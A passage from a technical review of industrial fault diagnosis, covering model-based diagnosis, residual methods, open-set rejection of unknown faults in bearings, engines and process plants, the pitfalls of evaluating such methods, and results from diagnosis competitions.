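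None of these steps uses knowledge of how adders fail. The engineer would reach the same four diagnoses if A1 had failed in a way nobody had ever seen. But a diagnosis such as "A1 is faulty" gives only the location of the fault, not whether a transistor burned out or a joint cracked, let alone why. That is enough to replace the adder but not to prevent the next failure.

### What the model leaves out

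Diagnosis from first principles replaces the list of faults with a list of parts, which can also be incomplete. Suppose a blob of solder grounds the middle of the three wires that carry M1's output. M1 computes 6, which is 110 in binary, but the adder receives 100, which is 4. The outputs are 10 and 12, as in the example. The engineer measures 4 after M1, replaces M1 and measures 4 again, because every part in the description works. De Kleer and Williams allow "the absence of any short circuits" to count as an assumption that can fail, like the health of a part, but someone still has to write down that assumption for each pair of wires that might touch.

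The grease in the kitchen wall raises the same difficulty. A description that covers only the filter, the pump and the hose yields three diagnoses, one for each part, and all of them are wrong. If the owner then tests the parts and adds the observation that all three work, the observations contradict the description, and Reiter shows that no diagnosis exists in that case. This result is the counterpart of a rejection, and it proves that the description is wrong somewhere, but the owner had to clear every part in the description to reach it. A plumber suspects the wall sooner because plumbers know that washing machines drain into a house's plumbing, and some researchers hope to get such general knowledge from language models.

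A wrong equation in the model produces false conflicts, which can exclude the true cause, while a gap in the model usually just makes the diagnosis vaguer. De Kleer and Williams give the example of an inverter, a component that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If its model predicts the output from the input but not the input from the output, the program misses some conflicts and keeps diagnoses it could have ruled out.

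Their procedure also assumes that a measured value stays the same, which excludes intermittent faults and parts whose behavior depends on past inputs. Finding every combination of faults in a large device takes too much computation, so in practice a program looks for the most probable combinations first.

### Fault modes with room for an unknown one

Describing only healthy behaviour also leaves out what engineers know about common failures. *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (de Kleer and Williams, 1989) gives the example of a light bulb. A program that has only a description of how a healthy bulb behaves treats a burned-out bulb and a bulb that glows permanently, even when disconnected, as equally likely.

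Earlier programs did use fault models, but the models had to be complete. SOPHIE, an early program for teaching electronic troubleshooting, had an exhaustive set of fault modes for each component and cleared a component that was in none of them. It would therefore clear a component that had failed in an unlisted way, so it too relied on the closed-set assumption.

De Kleer and Williams instead give each part a set of behavioural modes with prior probabilities, including an "unknown" mode that makes no predictions, so no observation can contradict it. Their example has three inverters in a row, A, B and C. Each works with probability 0.99. The most likely fault, with probability 0.008, is an output stuck at 1 for A and B, and at 0 for C. The opposite fault (stuck at 0 for A and B, and at 1 for C) and the unknown mode each have probability 0.001.

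With an input of 0, the last inverter should output 1, but it outputs 0. The program multiplies each diagnosis's prior probability by 1 if the diagnosis predicted this reading and by 0 if the diagnosis contradicts it. If the diagnosis makes no prediction, the factor is one half, because the reading could have been either 0 or 1. The program then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Next the engineer tries an input of 1, for which a healthy circuit outputs 0.

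| Diagnosis | After the first test | If the second test gives 0 | If the second test gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B stuck at 1 | 43% | 45% | 0% |
| C stuck at 0 | 43% | 45% | 0% |
| A stuck at 0 | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Unknown mode in A | 3% | 1% | about 33% |
| Unknown mode in B | 3% | 1% | about 33% |
| Unknown mode in C | 3% | 1% | about 33% |

De Kleer and Williams consider the case where the second test gives 0, which makes the unknown modes less likely. An output of 1 would contradict all the sticking faults, since a stuck inverter makes the final output the same for both inputs. Only the unknown modes would remain possible, and measurements between the inverters could then find the faulty one. The method can therefore identify a known fault when one fits and still locate the faulty component when none does.

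This takes more computation. With $n$ parts and $k$ modes per part, there are $k^n$ combinations instead of $2^n$, so ten parts with four modes each have over a million combinations instead of 1,024. De Kleer and Williams kept the computation manageable by usually tracking only about five leading diagnoses and ignoring any less than a hundredth as probable as the best one. They tested the program on circuits of up to 400 gates.

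The prior for the unknown mode is harder to justify because, like $P_0$, the probability that a case belongs to no known class, it isn't based on data. If C fails in a new way that outputs 0 in both tests, the program assigns a probability of 45% to "stuck at 0" and about 1% to the correct answer, an unknown mode in C. Peter Struss, who worked on the same problem, argued against both the probabilities and the unknown mode, and preferred to use fault models only when the reasoning required them.

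### Residuals in tanks and engines

In a digital circuit, an output of 10 where the model predicts 12 is a plain contradiction. Tanks and engines have noisy sensors and continuously changing quantities, so engineers work with residuals. A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value that a model of the healthy system predicts, and it counts as a contradiction once it exceeds a threshold. Each residual depends on only some of the system's parts, and those parts form a conflict set when the residual exceeds its threshold.

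*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the design with water flowing through three tanks in a row, with a valve after each. Sensors measure the inflow, the pressure in the first tank and the flow between the second and third. The inflow and the first pressure determine how much water reaches the second tank. Together with the equations for valve 1 and tank 2, these measurements predict the flow into the third tank. A residual based on this prediction depends only on tank 1, valve 1 and tank 2. The equations allow other residuals that leave out a different part.

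| Location of the fault | Residual without the parts after tank 2 | Residual without valve 1 | Residual without tank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve 1 | trips | silent | trips |
| Tank 1 | trips | trips | trips |
| Tank 2 | trips | trips | silent |
| Valve 2, tank 3 or valve 3 | silent | trips | trips |

The four patterns differ, so the residuals can separate the four locations without any recordings of faults. The last row contains three parts because no sensor lies beyond the second valve. Any residual that depends on one of these parts depends on all three, so more data from the existing sensors cannot separate them.

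The table is less reliable when a residual does not trip. Suppose the first and third residuals trip and the second does not. The table points to valve 1, but a small leak in tank 1 could also trip those two residuals and leave the second below its threshold. Both diagnoses therefore remain logically possible. A leak failed to trip a residual in this way in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, a 2019 study that simulated two tanks and trained its networks only on healthy data. The leak tripped two residuals that had only two equations in common, which located it correctly. A third residual should also have tripped but did not, and an engineer who took this as proof that the parts it monitors were healthy would have ruled out the true location.

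False alarms are more harmful than missed alarms in this kind of reasoning. As Mohammadi and colleagues explain, a residual that trips wrongly can eliminate the true cause from the candidates, while one that fails to trip leaves it there.

Traditionally, engineers derived the predictions from detailed physical models, which take a lot of time and expertise to build. Newer methods keep the structure of the equations (which quantity depends on which) and train neural networks on healthy operation to fill in the rest. Other hybrids keep the physical model and learn its usual errors. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review, found two such studies of fault detection, both on batteries. One trained a network on the voltage errors a battery model makes in healthy cells, then subtracted those errors before looking for internal short circuits.

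### When the model does not know

Learned predictions are untrustworthy in conditions that the training data did not cover. Mohammadi and colleagues deal with this by training several networks for each residual. Each network $m$ predicts a mean $\hat\mu_m$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_m^2$ for the noise. The average of the variances estimates the noise in the system, and the spread of the means estimates how unfamiliar the conditions are:

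$$U_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat\mu_m - \hat\mu_*)^2,$$

where $\hat\mu_*$ is the average of the $M$ means. If this spread exceeds a limit, the residual is "out of range" and gives no evidence. Otherwise it signals a fault when it exceeds about 2.6 times its predicted standard deviation, which corresponds to a 1% false-alarm rate on the training data. Suppose the networks all predict a pressure near 100 with a standard deviation of 2. A reading of 110 is then a fault. If their predictions range from 80 to 120, the same reading gives no evidence.

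They compared this rule with a fixed threshold with no range check, using simulated tanks, the system that doses urea into a truck's exhaust, and a car engine that has since served as a benchmark for open competitions. A false alarm here means ruling out "no fault" when the system is healthy, and a miss means leaving "no fault" as a possibility when the system is faulty.

| System | False alarms, fixed threshold | False alarms, new rule | Misses, fixed threshold | Misses, new rule |
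|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated tanks | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust | 15.0% | 3.7% | 36.5% | 50.9% |
| Car engine | 2.5% | 0.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

False alarms fell by roughly three quarters or more, and a combined measure of diagnostic error also fell on all three systems. But on the truck, the new rule missed half of the faulty cases.

The method is especially weak on new faults, because an unseen fault is likely to push the system into unfamiliar conditions. Open-set classifiers treat unfamiliar readings as evidence of an unknown fault, but the range check discards them. In one test on the truck, a fault that the chosen residual should detect caused both alarms and "out of range" results. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the range check could hide real faults. It helped in their data because harmless changes in operating conditions outnumbered the faults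 it hid.

Sensors also limit diagnosis, because a fault often starts where nothing is measured and shows up only after it has spread. In *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability*, Niggemann, Ehrhardt and Diedrich (2026) train a network on normal data to estimate the unmeasured quantities, such as a pump's performance from the flow downstream. The method gives an uncertainty range to each measured or estimated value and another to its predicted normal value. A lasting gap between the two ranges is a symptom, and the component whose symptom began first is the suspected cause. If the starting times are too close to separate, the method returns a group of candidates.

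On artificial networks of 30 components, this group or single answer included the true cause in at least 99% of cases. With 120 components the share was about 97%, but the method also raised alarms in roughly 40% of the healthy recordings. When the experimenters combined hidden sensors, noise, delays and weak faults, the share of cases that included the true cause fell to 47%. Adding physical rules about permissible values to the training raised it to 66%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the study's 90 comparisons. Adding rules about directions and delays as well gave only 60%.

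Training needs no fault data, but the method needs a finite list of components and fault types, with the quantities that each fault would disturb. A fault outside the list may still disturb one of those quantities, and the method would then attribute the disturbance to a listed fault.

### Classifying residuals instead of raw readings

Residual patterns indicate where a fault is, and recordings of past faults help to name it. A group at Linköping University in Sweden has combined the two in several ways. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) builds residuals from neural networks that follow the engine's physical structure. This adds some of the information about causes that a detector trained only on healthy data lacks. *Combining model-based diagnosis and data-driven anomaly classifiers for fault isolation*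 (Jung, Ng and colleagues, 2018) feeds such residuals into classifiers that each learn one class and flag whatever falls outside it. The system could identify unknown faults on an engine, and it could recognise several simultaneous faults after training on single ones.

*Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis Analysis and Open-Set Classification of Time-Series Data* (Lundgren and Jung, 2020) develops the idea into a method that returns every plausible fault. The method divides the residuals into batches and describes each batch by a normal distribution. It compares a new batch $p$ with a training batch $q$ using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/q)$ over data from $p$. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For a single residual with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both batches, it is $(\mu_p - \mu_q)^2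 / 2\sigma^2$, where $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$ are the batch means.

The distance from a new batch to a class is its divergence from the most similar training batch of that class. Suppose the new batch has mean 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. If the nearest healthy batch has mean 0, the nearest sensor-fault batch 0.2 and the nearest leak batch 0.4, the distances are 12.5, 4.5 and 0.5. With a threshold of 1 for each class, the method rejects "healthy" and "sensor fault" and keeps "leak". If both faults had been under their thresholds, it would have returned both, and a technician could start with the closer one. If the method rejects every class, it returns "unknown". Each class's threshold is set from the distances among its own training batches, so that about 5% of those batches would be rejected.

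This design suits the engine because its faults can be hard to tell apart. A leak in the intake manifold and a faulty pressure sensor in the same manifold affect the residuals in similar ways, so a diagnosis that named only one fault would often be wrong. Lundgren and Jung add that an unknown fault is always possible, even when a known one fits.

An "unknown" from this method can mean either a new kind of fault or a known fault of a new size. The training data for the leak came from holes of 4 and 6 millimetres. A much larger hole might give a batch with mean 1.0, at a distance of 18 from the nearest leak batch, and the method would classify it as unknown. A large leak should still trip the residuals that depend on the manifold, so the technician would know where to look, though not whether the fault was new.

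### Naming a fault from its description

Zero-shot diagnosis aims to identify a fault that has no recordings. In the attribute-based form, engineers describe every fault by its properties, and the program learns the properties instead of the faults. In the Tennessee Eastman process, for example, fault 4 is a step change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, fault 5 is the same change in the condenser's cooling water, and fault 11 is a random fluctuation in the reactor's cooling water temperature. Suppose the program trains on these three faults, while fault 12, a random fluctuation in the condenser's cooling water temperature, is withheld.

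One classifier learns to distinguish steps from fluctuations, and another learns to distinguish the reactor from the condenser. For a recording of fault 12, they might give "fluctuation" 90% and "condenser" 80%. If the two properties are independent, the program multiplies the probabilities of the properties in each fault description.

| Fault | Description | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | fluctuation, condenser | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |
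| 11 | fluctuation, reactor | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| 5 | step, condenser | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% |
| 4 | step, reactor | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |

The program can identify fault 12 without recordings of it only because an engineer had already listed it as a possible fault and described its properties. Fault 12 therefore counts as known. The method makes up for missing recordings but keeps the closed-set assumption. If dirt slowly builds up inside the condenser and no description covers this, the program will still pick one of the four faults.

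The learned properties may also fail to transfer to new faults. The only condenser fault in the training data is a step, so the second classifier may have learned what a step in the condenser looks like, and that could be of little use for recognizing a fluctuation there. Training on more faults per property reduces this risk.

An engineer can learn more by reading the properties without forcing them to match a description. For the dirt, "condenser, neither a step nor a fluctuation" would be a useful first report, provided that each property is tested separately and can be rejected. Like a residual pattern, it would show the engineer where to look but not what the fault is.

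## Controlled experiments: fault classes withheld from training

To measure how well a method rejects unknown faults, researchers leave one or more classes of a labelled dataset out of training and then test the method on recordings of all the classes. The correct answer is "unknown" for a withheld fault and its label for any other fault.

These experiments don't require a method to identify the withheld fault, and none of the methods does more than label it "unknown". Li and colleagues withheld three Tennessee Eastman faults, one at a time: the loss of a feed (fault 6), a random fluctuation in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water (fault 12), and fault 20, whose cause nobody has published. Their network gives all three the same label. They count this as a limitation and suggest adding such faults to the training data once they are labeled.

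*A Novel Open-Set Domain Generalization Approach via Metalearning-Based Dual-Level Gradient Alignment* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of such work with Yu and colleagues, who combined a deep network with extreme value theory in 2022. OpenMax uses the same theory to judge the largest distances. Later researchers made the test harder by also changing the machine's speed or load between training and testing. Some let the method train on unlabelled recordings from the new conditions, though a plant may not have such recordings. In the strictest version, which Wan and colleagues use, the method gets no data from the new conditions until the test.

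### Naming known faults while rejecting new ones

Lou, Atoui and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Semi-Supervised Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Marine Machinery Systems*, report the two abilities separately. Their data come from a simulated ship propulsion system running at nine speeds. The faults are gradual decay of the propeller, the hull, the gas turbine's compressor and the gas turbine itself. They trained on the first three and withheld the turbine fault. Four of the methods they tested scored as follows, averaged over the nine speeds.

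| Method | Known faults named correctly | Unknown fault rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a 90% threshold | 99% | 26% |
| OpenMax | 93% | 35% |
| A separate one-class model for each fault | 86% | 93% |
| Lou and colleagues' method | 99% | 98% |

Based on the averages, the softmax threshold has an H-score of about 41%, compared with 99% for the new method. The threshold did best on known faults (99.9%) and worst on the unknown fault (6.5%) at the same ship speed, so an engineer who checked only the known faults would have thought it worked best at the speed where it handled the unknown fault worst.

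Lou and colleagues get their result by training on the test data. A first network learns the three known faults, and a statistical test then picks out the test recordings that fit none of them. Each of these is marked "unknown" if enough of its six nearest neighbours also fit none. A second network trains on the original data plus the recordings marked "unknown", then classifies the whole test set. It has therefore learned from unlabelled examples of the fault it has to reject, which made up a quarter of the test set. In a plant, the second network could not be trained until the new fault had produced a batch of recordings.

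The retraining probably accounts for much of the gain. When Lou and colleagues skipped the first network and picked out the unusual recordings from the raw sensor values, the retrained network still rejected 96% of the unknown cases and correctly identified 98% of the known ones.

Li and colleagues used no test data in training. Their network, FGCRN (fine-grained clustering and rejection network), learned normal operation and 12 faults of the Tennessee Eastman process, each in two operating modes. It divides each fault's recordings into as many clusters as there are modes. It then fits a Weibull curve to the largest distances within each cluster, much as OpenMax does for a whole class, and rejects a case that lies too far from its nearest cluster. FGCRN wrongly rejected 1.1% of the known cases and accepted 1.3% of the unknown ones. The six existing methods had accepted more than half of the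 unknown cases.

Using a single centre per fault instead of several clusters reduced overall accuracy from 98.0% to 89.9%, and accuracy in the worst of the 18 tests fell to 56.5%. But the engineer has to supply the number of modes, which may be unclear for a plant that drifts gradually between states.

On a real test rig at Wuhan University of Technology, the new method, FGCRN, was barely more accurate than the best existing one. The rig had two faults, a blocked pump and a blocked pipe, and Li and colleagues trained on one and withheld the other. FGCRN reached 99.7% overall accuracy. ViM, a score that uses a network's internal features as well as its final scores, reached 99.5%, and softmax thresholding reached 23%. But on the Tennessee Eastman process, ViM had averaged only 74% and softmax thresholding 83%, so an engineer can't safely choose a rejection method by its rank on a different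 machine.

The input can matter more than the rejection rule. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*, simulated the shaft vibration of the pumps that circulate water through a nuclear reactor. They turned each recording into an orbit plot, a picture of the shaft's path. Their method has one autoencoder per known class and rejects a case when no autoencoder reconstructs it well and its softmax confidence is low. They also tried adding recurrence plots, which mark pairs of moments when the shaft was in nearly the same position. The table gives the share of all test cases, known and unknown, that each method got right.

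| Method | Orbit plots only | With recurrence plots |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 76.6% | 76.1% |
| OpenMax | 67.8% | 91.6% |
| One autoencoder per class | 85.6% | 99.7% |

The extra pictures improved OpenMax by 24 points, three times the gap that remained between it and the autoencoders. They did not improve the softmax threshold.

Kim and colleagues report only this combined accuracy, which can be high even when a method rejects nothing. On data from a laboratory rotor, the softmax threshold scored exactly 75.0% in all five validation runs. The validation set had three known classes and one unknown, so if the four were equally common, a method that named every known case correctly and rejected nothing would also score 75.0%.

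### What makes an unknown fault hard to reject

Some faults are easy for any method. Li and colleagues' results for each withheld fault, averaged over six pairs of operating modes, show how much the choice of withheld fault matters. The figures are again shares of all test cases.

| Withheld fault | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | FGCRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: loss of a feed | 94% | 93% | 98% |
| 12: fluctuating condenser cooling water | 83% | 69% | 98% |
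| 20: cause not published | 72% | 57% | 98% |

About 43% of the test cases were unknown faults, so a method that named every known case correctly and rejected nothing would score about 57%. OpenMax caught almost none of fault 20. A lost feed probably disturbs so many measurements that it resembles no fault on the list, whereas fault 12 closely resembles a listed fault, fault 11, which is the same kind of fluctuation but in the reactor's cooling water.

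Similarity to a known fault also best explains a set of results on bearings. A rolling bearing has an inner ring, an outer ring and balls between them. Researchers at Case Western Reserve University machined pits of set diameters into these parts and recorded the vibration, and their recordings have become the field's most familiar test. Song and colleagues trained a model on a healthy bearing and four damaged ones: one with a 7-mil pit in a ball (a mil is a thousandth of an inch), one with a 21-mil pit in a ball, one with a 14-mil pit in the inner ring and one with a 14-mil pit in the outer ring. They then tested it on four withheld kinds of damage, one at a time.

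Their own method combines contrastive training with the prototype comparison described earlier, which they call a Hopfield energy score. The table gives the share of unknown cases that each method rejects when it wrongly rejects 5% of known cases.

| Withheld damage | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Contrastive training and Hopfield score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer ring, 7 mils | 100% | 100% | 100% |
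| Ball, 14 mils | 68% | 99% | 96% |
| Inner ring, 21 mils | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Outer ring, 21 mils | 51% | 100% | 74% |

Every withheld fault is a known type of damage in a new size or position. The smallest pit was the easiest to reject, so small size alone doesn't make a fault hard to reject. The 14-mil ball fault lies between two ball faults in the training data, and softmax missed a third of it. The 21-mil outer-ring fault was the hardest to reject. In a network without contrastive training, its recordings overlapped those of the 14-mil inner-ring fault, although the damage is in a different part. A withheld fault is hard to reject when the network's features for it resemble those for a training fault, and an engineer can't tell that from a list of fault names.

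Contrastive training is meant to separate such overlaps, and a figure from Song and colleagues shows it doing so for this fault. Yet the Hopfield score detected 89% of these cases without contrastive training and 74% with it. Over all four faults, the new method had a mean AUROC of 0.982, against 0.950 for softmax confidence. (Song and colleagues report 0.994 for their method, but their scores for the four individual faults average 0.982.) Plain Mahalanobis distance scored higher still, at 0.9996. The new method never mistook one known state for another, and most of its errors were known cases that it labelled "unknown".

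Withholding a faster-growing fault does not consistently raise or lower accuracy either. In a simulated stirred-tank reactor, Li and colleagues withheld two faults in which a process parameter decays, one twice as fast as the other. Softmax thresholding had an overall accuracy of 64% with the slow fault withheld and 52% with the fast one, while OpenMax had 56% with the slow fault withheld and 85% with the fast one. FGCRN scored about 98% or 99% in both cases.

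A change in operating conditions can greatly reduce a method's score, but larger changes don't always reduce it more. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on bearings from Paderborn University. The known classes were healthy bearings, inner-ring damage and outer-ring damage, and the unknown class was combined damage to both rings. When the sideways force on the bearing rose from 400 newtons in training to 1,000 in the test, with speed and torque unchanged, their method's H-score was 79.7%, and the six methods they compared it with scored between 53% and 65%. The opposite change, from 1,000 to 400, gave 88.2%. When the force rose to 1,000 and the torque also fell, the score was 97.9%. On the Case Western data, where the speed changed by at most 4%, their scores stayed between 94% and 99%.

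Wan and colleagues tested the same kind of shift on two bearing datasets and one gearbox dataset. Their training repeatedly splits the known data into simulated old and new conditions, and favours updates that help with both. Each fault has its own yes-or-no classifier, and the method labels a sample "unknown" if the winning classifier isn't confident enough. Its H-scores averaged 91.4%, 90.3% and 89.3% on the three datasets. Two of the rival methods, which paired an existing cross-condition network with OpenMax, scored 13 to 19 points lower.

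Better rejection of unknown faults can come with lower accuracy on known ones. On one Paderborn task, Wan and colleagues' method correctly diagnosed 87.1% of the known cases and rejected 91.6% of the unknown ones. A competing method that trains on artificially generated unknown faults diagnosed 89.7% of the known cases and rejected 82.0% of the unknown ones.

Combined faults don't seem especially hard to reject, even though they share features with their component faults, which are known. On a Paderborn task where the unknown fault combined inner-ring and outer-ring damage, Wan and colleagues' method rejected 96% of the unknown cases, and one of the OpenMax pairings rejected 65%. However, rejecting a combined fault is a poor answer, since a classifier with separate outputs can sometimes name both parts.

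### Why the scores are probably too high

The researcher chooses which faults count as unknown, and that choice can greatly affect the score. In the Tennessee Eastman experiments, softmax thresholding would have looked nearly as good as FGCRN if only fault 6 had been withheld. Most withheld faults are also closely related to the known ones. *Invariant Feature Learning and Open-Space Feature Synthesis for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a more serious case that can occur in industry, where a gearbox with records of only bearing faults develops a gear fault. In competitions with hidden test data, the people who build the methods don't choose the unknown faults.

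Researchers may also tune a method on faults that are supposed to be new to it. Wan and colleagues tried a range of rejection thresholds and kept the one with the best diagnostic accuracy. They also chose two training settings by average H-score on the Paderborn tasks, then reported results on the same tasks. Zhu and colleagues set the limit for their distance ratio at 0.3 after comparing H-scores on three of the eight Paderborn tasks, where scores dropped sharply above 0.4.

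Two of the studies handled this better. Song and colleagues set their working threshold from known faults alone, so that it rejected 5% of the training cases. Kim and colleagues tuned their methods on one group of unknown faults and tested on another. In their simulation the two groups overlapped, because they tuned on oil whirl, an instability of the shaft in its oil film, and two of the three test faults were oil whirl combined with unbalance. On the laboratory rotor the groups were better separated, since they tuned on oil whirl and tested on rubbing. Their method still got 99.0% of all cases right, against 97.0% for OpenMax and 79.9% for the softmax threshold.

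Training on unlabelled test data is also an advantage, though its size varies. Wan and colleagues compared their method with three that train on such data. Two of these did slightly better on average, by 0.3 and 1.5 points on one gearbox task. The third did much worse, trailing by 19 points on one bearing task. Training on test data does not make up for a weak method, but comparing the two kinds of method directly is unfair to those trained without it.

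Unknown faults are also far more common in these tests than in a plant. Li and colleagues tested on every recording of the unknown fault but only a tenth of the recordings of known faults. About 99% of FGCRN's rejections in such a test are correct, but that share would fall to 64% if only 2% of the cases were unknown.

Machined damage differs from wear, and the Paderborn collection includes both. Its makers found that a classifier trained on artificial damage did poorly on bearings that had worn out in accelerated lifetime tests. Only three of its bearings developed combined damage naturally. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* left them out of its main experiments because three are too few to support a conclusion. In Zhu and colleagues' Paderborn tasks, however, combined damage is the only unknown class. Wan and colleagues also tested on bearings from a working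 factory, with naturally developed defects such as missing rolling elements. Their average H-score there was 84.5%, five to seven points below their laboratory results, and the OpenMax pairings scored 17 and 18 points below that.

The most serious doubt arises when recordings of the same bearing appear in both the training set and the test set. A network can then learn to recognise the individual bearing and recall its label, without learning what the fault looks like. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* examined 18 bearing studies from 2025. Eight split their recordings at random and nine split them by operating condition, and both methods let the same bearing into both sets. One did not explain its split. Nearly all 18 reported accuracies above 97%. When earlier researchers kept each bearing in only one set, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and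 60%.

A fall like that could also come from training on fewer bearings. To rule this out, the same study kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. In one simulation of 48 bearings, each bearing had its own signature alongside the signs of a fault, and no classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy using the signs of the fault alone. Classifiers exceeded that limit when tested on bearings they had seen in training. The leak also made a logistic regression look better than a simple decision tree on these familiar bearings, but the tree was better on new ones when training included four or more bearings.

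In open-set tests, the leak lets a method score well by recognising bearings instead of faults. Each combination of fault type and size in the Case Western data comes from its own bearing, so when Song and colleagues withheld a fault, they also withheld a bearing. The known faults in their test came from bearings that the network had trained on. A method that merely recognised individual bearings would accept the familiar ones, reject the new one and score perfectly. In a plant, it would then reject an ordinary inner-ring fault in a newly fitted bearing. Zhu and colleagues' Case Western tasks have the same weakness, because they divide the data by speed and the same bearings ran at every speed.

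Wan and colleagues came closest to a test without this leak when they trained on one laboratory's machine and tested on another's, so that the known faults in the test also came from new bearings. Their H-score was 60% when they trained on the Huazhong University of Science and Technology rig and tested on the Paderborn one, with 43% of the classes unknown, and 71% in the other direction, with 29% unknown. The rival methods did worse on both tasks. The two machines differ in more than their bearings, so the leak cannot explain all of the drop from about 90%, but 60% to 71% is probably a better guide to what a plant could expect from a method trained on somebody else's machine.

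## Open competitions: unknown faults in hidden test data

In a competition with hidden test data, the organisers choose the unknown faults, and all entrants face the same test after designing their methods without seeing those faults. Entrants therefore cannot withhold a fault that happens to suit their method or tune a threshold on it, as some of the laboratory researchers did.

How strict the test is depends on the rules. Linköping University's *IFAC Safeprocess 2024 Competition* (2023) sets out the terms of its 2024 contest on engine faults. Each team could submit one program, which received secret recordings one reading at a time and could not revise earlier answers. Zindi, a platform for data competitions, set looser terms for its contest on mobile-network faults, *The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge by ITU* (2025). Each team could make 300 submissions and see scores on about half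 of the test questions while the contest was open, and a team can learn a good deal about hidden questions from that many scores.

Hidden data may also contain only known faults, of a new size or in new operating conditions. Doing well on those is useful, but it doesn't show that a method can reject a new kind of fault.

### The 2023 spacecraft propulsion challenge

A contest at a 2023 Asia-Pacific conference on machine health included a new class in its hidden test data. The recordings came from a simulator developed with the Japanese space agency, JAXA. PHM Society's *PHMAP 2023 Conference Data Challenge* describes the simulated system, which pushes pressurised water through four valves that stand in for thrusters. The valves open and close three times in 1.2 seconds, sending pressure waves through the pipes, and sensors record the pressure 1,000 times a second.

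The training data covered normal operation and two kinds of anomaly, air bubbles and valve faults. An air bubble at one of eight places changes the speed of sound in the water and so slightly alters the pressure waves. A faulty valve opens only partway. The test data also included anomalies that the organisers did not describe. Entrants had to separate normal recordings from abnormal ones, then sort the abnormal ones into bubbles, valve faults and unknown anomalies. They also had to locate the bubble or faulty valve and estimate how far the valve had opened.

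The organisers also varied the spacecraft, taking the training data from spacecraft 1, 2 and 3 and the test data from 1 and 4. Valves differ slightly in their timing, so each spacecraft has its own pattern, and a method that rejects everything unfamiliar would label healthy recordings from spacecraft 4 "unknown". The usual bearing experiments can't reveal this mistake, because the only new bearing in the test is the one with the withheld fault.

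Entrants dealt with the unknown class in different ways. Minami and Lee (2023), in *PHM for Spacecraft Propulsion Systems*, sorted recordings into four health states by their similarity to other recordings. With no examples of the unknown anomaly to learn from, a similarity method has to recognise it by its lack of resemblance to everything else, which is a form of distance rejection. A second model, using physics-based features, then found the faulty valve and its opening. Another team filtered out unknown cases first and passed the rest to XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. Aimiyekagbon, Lowen and colleagues (2023), in *Expert-Informed Hierarchical Diagnostics of Multiple Fault Modes of a Spacecraft Propulsion System*, used expert knowledge to break the diagnosis into a hierarchy of decisions.

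The contest's total score is a poor guide to how well these filters worked. An entrant earned 10 points for recognising that a recording was abnormal and another 10 for identifying the right type, with double points for spacecraft 4. A team that labelled every unknown anomaly a bubble would still have earned half the points on those cases, plus its points on the known ones. Judging how well the filters rejected unknown anomalies would require separate scores for the unknown and known cases.

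The simulated data were also cleaner than data from a real spacecraft. Most entries relied on the pressure being very stable before the valves opened, but in practice operational noise and recent valve movements would disturb it.

### Engine faults of unfamiliar sizes

The Linköping contest's benchmark, LiU-ICE, contains real measurements from the air path of a four-cylinder Volvo engine on a test bench. The data consist of eight sensor signals and two control signals, sampled 20 times a second while the engine follows a standard half-hour driving cycle. The four known faults are a leak in the intake manifold and wrong readings from the sensors for intercooler pressure, manifold pressure and air flow. The organisers created the sensor faults by multiplying the reading by a constant, such as 0.9 for a sensor that reads 10% low. Each fault starts about two minutes into a recording.

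Entrants received one healthy recording, seven faulty ones and a set of 94 equations describing the engine, without the equations' parameter values. Jung and colleagues analysed those equations and showed that the existing sensors are in principle enough to detect all four faults and tell them apart. For every reading, an entry had to report whether there was a fault and weight the four known faults and "none of the known faults" so that the weights added up to one.

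*A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) describes the six solutions and their results on 17 hidden recordings. All six could answer "unknown", but the only faults in the hidden data were the four known types, in sizes missing from the training data. For example, the faulty manifold-pressure sensor always read too low in training and the faulty air-flow sensor always read too high, while the hidden recordings included errors in both directions.

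The organisers kept the exact scoring measures secret until after the competition to discourage teams from tailoring their programs to them. The table gives averages over the hidden recordings. The last column is the share of correctly detected cases in which the entry ranked the true fault first.

| Solution | False alarms | Faults detected | True fault ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
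| 2 | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| 6 | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

The six programs detected faults at fairly similar rates, but their false alarms ranged from none to more than two thirds of healthy readings. Jung and colleagues think changes in the laboratory's air pressure and temperature between recordings probably caused the false alarms, because the conditions were new to the programs.

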